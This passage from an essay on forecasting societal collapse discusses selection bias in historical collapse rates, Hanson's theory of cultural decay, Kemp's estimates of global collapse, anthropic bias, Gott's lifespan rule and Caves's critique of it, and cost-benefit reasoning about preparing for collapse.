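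Suppose that 20 out of 100 states are close to collapse, and that neighbours conquer 12 of them before they collapse. Historians will record eight collapses, although 20 would have happened without conquest. A reader of Manheim's post replied that invasions also caused collapses, so fewer invasions could make the present safer. If raids and invasions had brought ten of the 20 states close to collapse, a world without them would have ten collapses, hardly more than the recorded eight. Manheim agreed that a longer version of the post should discuss this. Manheim's argument is a good reason to distrust the measured share of severe endings, but it does not establish that the ancient rate is a lower bound.

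### Hanson's argument from cultural decay

The economist Robin Hanson thinks success itself tends to end in decline. In *Civs Rot*, he starts from a four-stage pattern in which a region is poor, divided and stable, then rich, united and rising, then rich, united and falling, and finally poor, divided and stable again.

Historians pick out the second stage because it is impressive, which explains why the region was less impressive before. Hanson argues that this selection cannot explain why a society turns from rising to falling while its wealth and size are still much the same. He infers that something else got worse, which he calls culture. On his account, a society occasionally has an unusually good culture by luck, and its culture then drifts back towards the average. Growth fails first, and wealth and size decline later. Great wealth and size may speed up the drift, because they leave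 fewer competing local cultures and change the conditions a culture has to adapt to. Hanson compares this with successful companies, which often decline even when well-paid managers try hard to prevent it.

If Hanson is right, a country's wealth is little reassurance, and forecasters should pay more attention to whether its growth is slowing. But selection could explain more of the pattern than he allows, because periods picked for their exceptionally fast growth will usually be followed by slower growth, even if culture has not changed. He also does not measure culture separately from the rise and fall it is supposed to explain.

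One reader of the post pointed out that populations of predators and prey can rise and crash repeatedly while their rates of reproduction and starvation stay the same. A society might likewise turn from growth to decline without any change in its culture. Hanson gives no typical length for the stages, so forecasters cannot use his theory to calculate a probability for the next 50 years. At most, it justifies a small adjustment to a forecast when growth slows, and only if the forecaster has not already counted the slowdown as evidence of something else.

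### A collapse of the whole world

The 4 per cent forecast is for one state, and a forecaster cannot extend it to the world because no worldwide society has ever collapsed. Manheim points out that the wider economy helped to contain the damage after the Second World War and after the fall of communism in eastern Europe. A global collapse would leave no outsiders to help, or to take over as Rome did from Greece.

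Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest the death of at least a tenth of humanity as a rough threshold for a global catastrophe, and they treat global collapse as one kind of global catastrophe. According to the *Peace Magazine* review, Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20 to 50 per cent. Over 75 years, that equals a constant risk of 0.3 to 0.9 per cent a year.

Kemp does not give a more precise timing. Tangermann's *Rude Awakening* reports that he told *The Guardian*, "We can't put a date on Doomsday." He also called "self-termination", or self-inflicted collapse, the most likely outcome. Both statements can be true, but if the chance before 2100 is at most 50 per cent, "most likely" must refer to a longer period. His range is also based on his judgement about nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, because there is no count of past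 cases from which to calculate it.

The years since the Second World War are too few to test Kemp's estimate. With a risk of 0.9 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding a global collapse over the 75 years from 1951 to 2025 would have been about 50 per cent. With a risk of 4 per cent a year, it would still have been 5 per cent.

Even a very long record can mislead about the risk of catastrophes that could kill everyone. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argue that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, so life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't show that such catastrophes are extremely rare. They therefore looked for a limit on the risk from cosmic disasters that avoids this bias.

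*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to explain the bias. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens and Q the chance that humans survive it or still evolve afterwards. Among all the possible histories that contain human observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Only about 9 per cent of the histories with survivors would then include a catastrophe, so someone who estimated the risk from the past alone would put it at less than a fifth of its true size. This bias almost disappears when most people would survive. It therefore matters a great deal for estimates of extinction risk, but hardly at all for the collapse of a state, which usually leaves plenty of people to record it.

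### Gott's estimate from age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a method that needs no past cases. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) quotes his account of thinking of it while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969. Gott had no reason to think he was seeing the Wall at a special time, so there was a 50 per cent chance that he was in the middle half of its life. At the start of that half, a quarter of its life would have passed, so it would last another three times its present age. At the end, three quarters would have passed, so it would last another third of its present age. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott gave it a 50 per cent chance of lasting another two and two-thirds to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

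In general, the rule gives

P(future lifetime is at least Y times present age) = 1 / (1 + Y)

For the 250-year-old state, 50 years is a fifth of its present age, so Y is 0.2. The state has an 83 per cent chance of lasting that long and a 17 per cent chance of ending first. This is close to the estimates from past lifespans, but only because 250 years is close to the average lifespan. A ten-year-old state would have an 83 per cent chance of ending within 50 years, and a thousand-year-old state only a 5 per cent chance.

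Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960. By Gott's rule, about 14 of them should have disappeared between 1970 and 2020, but all 17 still exist. Some have had civil wars or lost control of much of their territory, so the rule might look better as a forecast of state failure, but it doesn't distinguish state failure from a country's disappearance.

Caves, a physicist, argued that Gott had applied a true statement about groups to individual cases. If someone picks things at random without knowing their ages, half of them will be in the first half of their lives. Once a thing's age is known, however, the right method is to take what is known about lifespans in general, rule out those shorter than that age, and work out the chances from the rest. For example, suppose an atom decays at random after 20 minutes on average and is already 15 minutes old. Gott's rule gives it a 20 per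 cent chance of lasting at least another hour, but the real chance is 5 per cent, whatever the atom's age.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes an attempt to settle the argument with a bet. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were more than ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 per dog that it would not live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won $6,000.

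Gott has tested the rule on large groups. *Space Longevity* applied the 95 per cent version to the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993 and found a success rate of 94.55 per cent, with one case still undecided. Caves would expect this result from a group that mixes new and long-serving leaders. It does not show that the rule works for a particular leader whose time in office is already known.

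Caves concludes that Gott's rule is reasonable only for something with no identifiable time scale. The average lifespan of states is such a time scale, so a forecaster who knows it does not need the rule. The rule also gives very wide ranges. For the 250-year-old state, the 95 per cent range is from about six to 9,750 more years. For the human species, Gott's range is 5,100 to 7.8 million years, which Roman considers too wide to be informative.

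The doomsday argument is a related argument based on numbers of people instead of years. If each person is equally likely to come anywhere in the order of human births, we are probably not among the very first. In Roman's example, 60 billion births so far imply with 95 per cent confidence that there will be no more than 1.2 trillion in total. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends this kind of reasoning and concludes that the risk of a global catastrophe is above 0.2 per cent a year. Gott's formula gives nearly the same figure, since about 130 million births a year are 0.2 per cent of 60 billion. But the calculation takes no account of weapons, diseases or harvests, so the estimate would be the same if every country gave up its nuclear weapons tomorrow.

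### Two arguments that prove too much

A state can be almost certain to end within a thousand years and still have only a 14 per cent chance of ending within 50. It therefore does not follow that our civilisation will fall soon because every civilisation falls, though many people argue this. Their premise is nearly true by definition, because a state that is still standing does not count as a past one.

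The argument is stronger without the word "soon". States have ended often enough that nobody should assume their own is permanent, and a 14 per cent chance of termination is high for something that would affect a whole population. Arguing that the danger is greater now requires evidence about the present, such as a warning sign with a known rate of false alarms.

The failure of past doomsday prophecies is weak evidence that present forecasts are wrong, because a date worked out from scripture and a risk estimated from climate data rest on different evidence. Thompson (2024), in *Taking Issue*, mentions thousands of failed prophecies in two millennia of Christian history. Sleigh, in *Deciding a date for the end of the world*, includes in this history a 2017 estimate from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, which gave humans a 5 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the century.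 Unlike most prophecies, this estimate would not be proved wrong if humans survived.

Kemp makes a similar point about the 1920s, when Winston Churchill warned that humanity had become able to exterminate itself. He says that earlier fears do not invalidate those warnings or present ones. Every past prediction of human extinction must also have failed, because nobody would be left to count a correct one. Survivors can check predictions that a state will fall, so the failure of those predictions cannot be excused in the same way.

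Past failures count against a forecaster who keeps using the same method. If a method gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster in each decade, and five decades pass without one, the method is probably bad, because a run that long would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if the method were right. Ehrlich's readers had good reason to trust him less after the 1970s. But anyone who stops trusting such a forecaster should still estimate the risk of collapse from the base rate, which is above zero.

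### Stating a forecast and preparing without a date

A forecast is only useful if other people can check it and see where it came from. It should name the event, the period, the probability and the reference class. For the 250-year-old state, it might read as follows:

"There is a 4 per cent chance that, by the end of 2076, the national government will lose control of most of its territory or population for at least ten years, while output per person falls by at least a third. The estimate starts from the lifespans of premodern states and the record since 1945. It assumes that a quarter of state endings are severe and that today's warning signs are 1.5 times as common before a collapse as at other times."

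A reader who thinks only a tenth of endings are severe can use that figure instead and recalculate the forecast. The thresholds of ten years and a third are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents anyone in 2076 from calling a bad recession a collapse. Testing the method would still require such forecasts for many countries.

People can prepare for a collapse without knowing its date, just as homeowners insure against fire. Suppose a severe collapse would cost a country $10 trillion, and a programme of food reserves and backup power would reduce the loss by a tenth. At a probability of 4 per cent, the programme would save $40 billion on average, so it would be worth spending up to that much on it over the 50 years. This value depends on the probability of collapse. At 0.4 per cent, the lowest figure in the table, the programme would be worth only $4 billion.

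Because the probability of collapse is so uncertain, measures that also help in ordinary emergencies are the easiest to justify. Qing China's granaries, for example, would have been worth having even if the risk of collapse had been tiny. Gott doesn't predict a date for extinction, but he wants humanity to begin colonising space very soon. That would be much more expensive than granaries and would help less in a famine.

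A predicted date matters more for precautions that people cannot keep up for long. A government can maintain grain stores and spare transformers for 50 years, but it cannot keep a city evacuated or its whole army on alert for that long.
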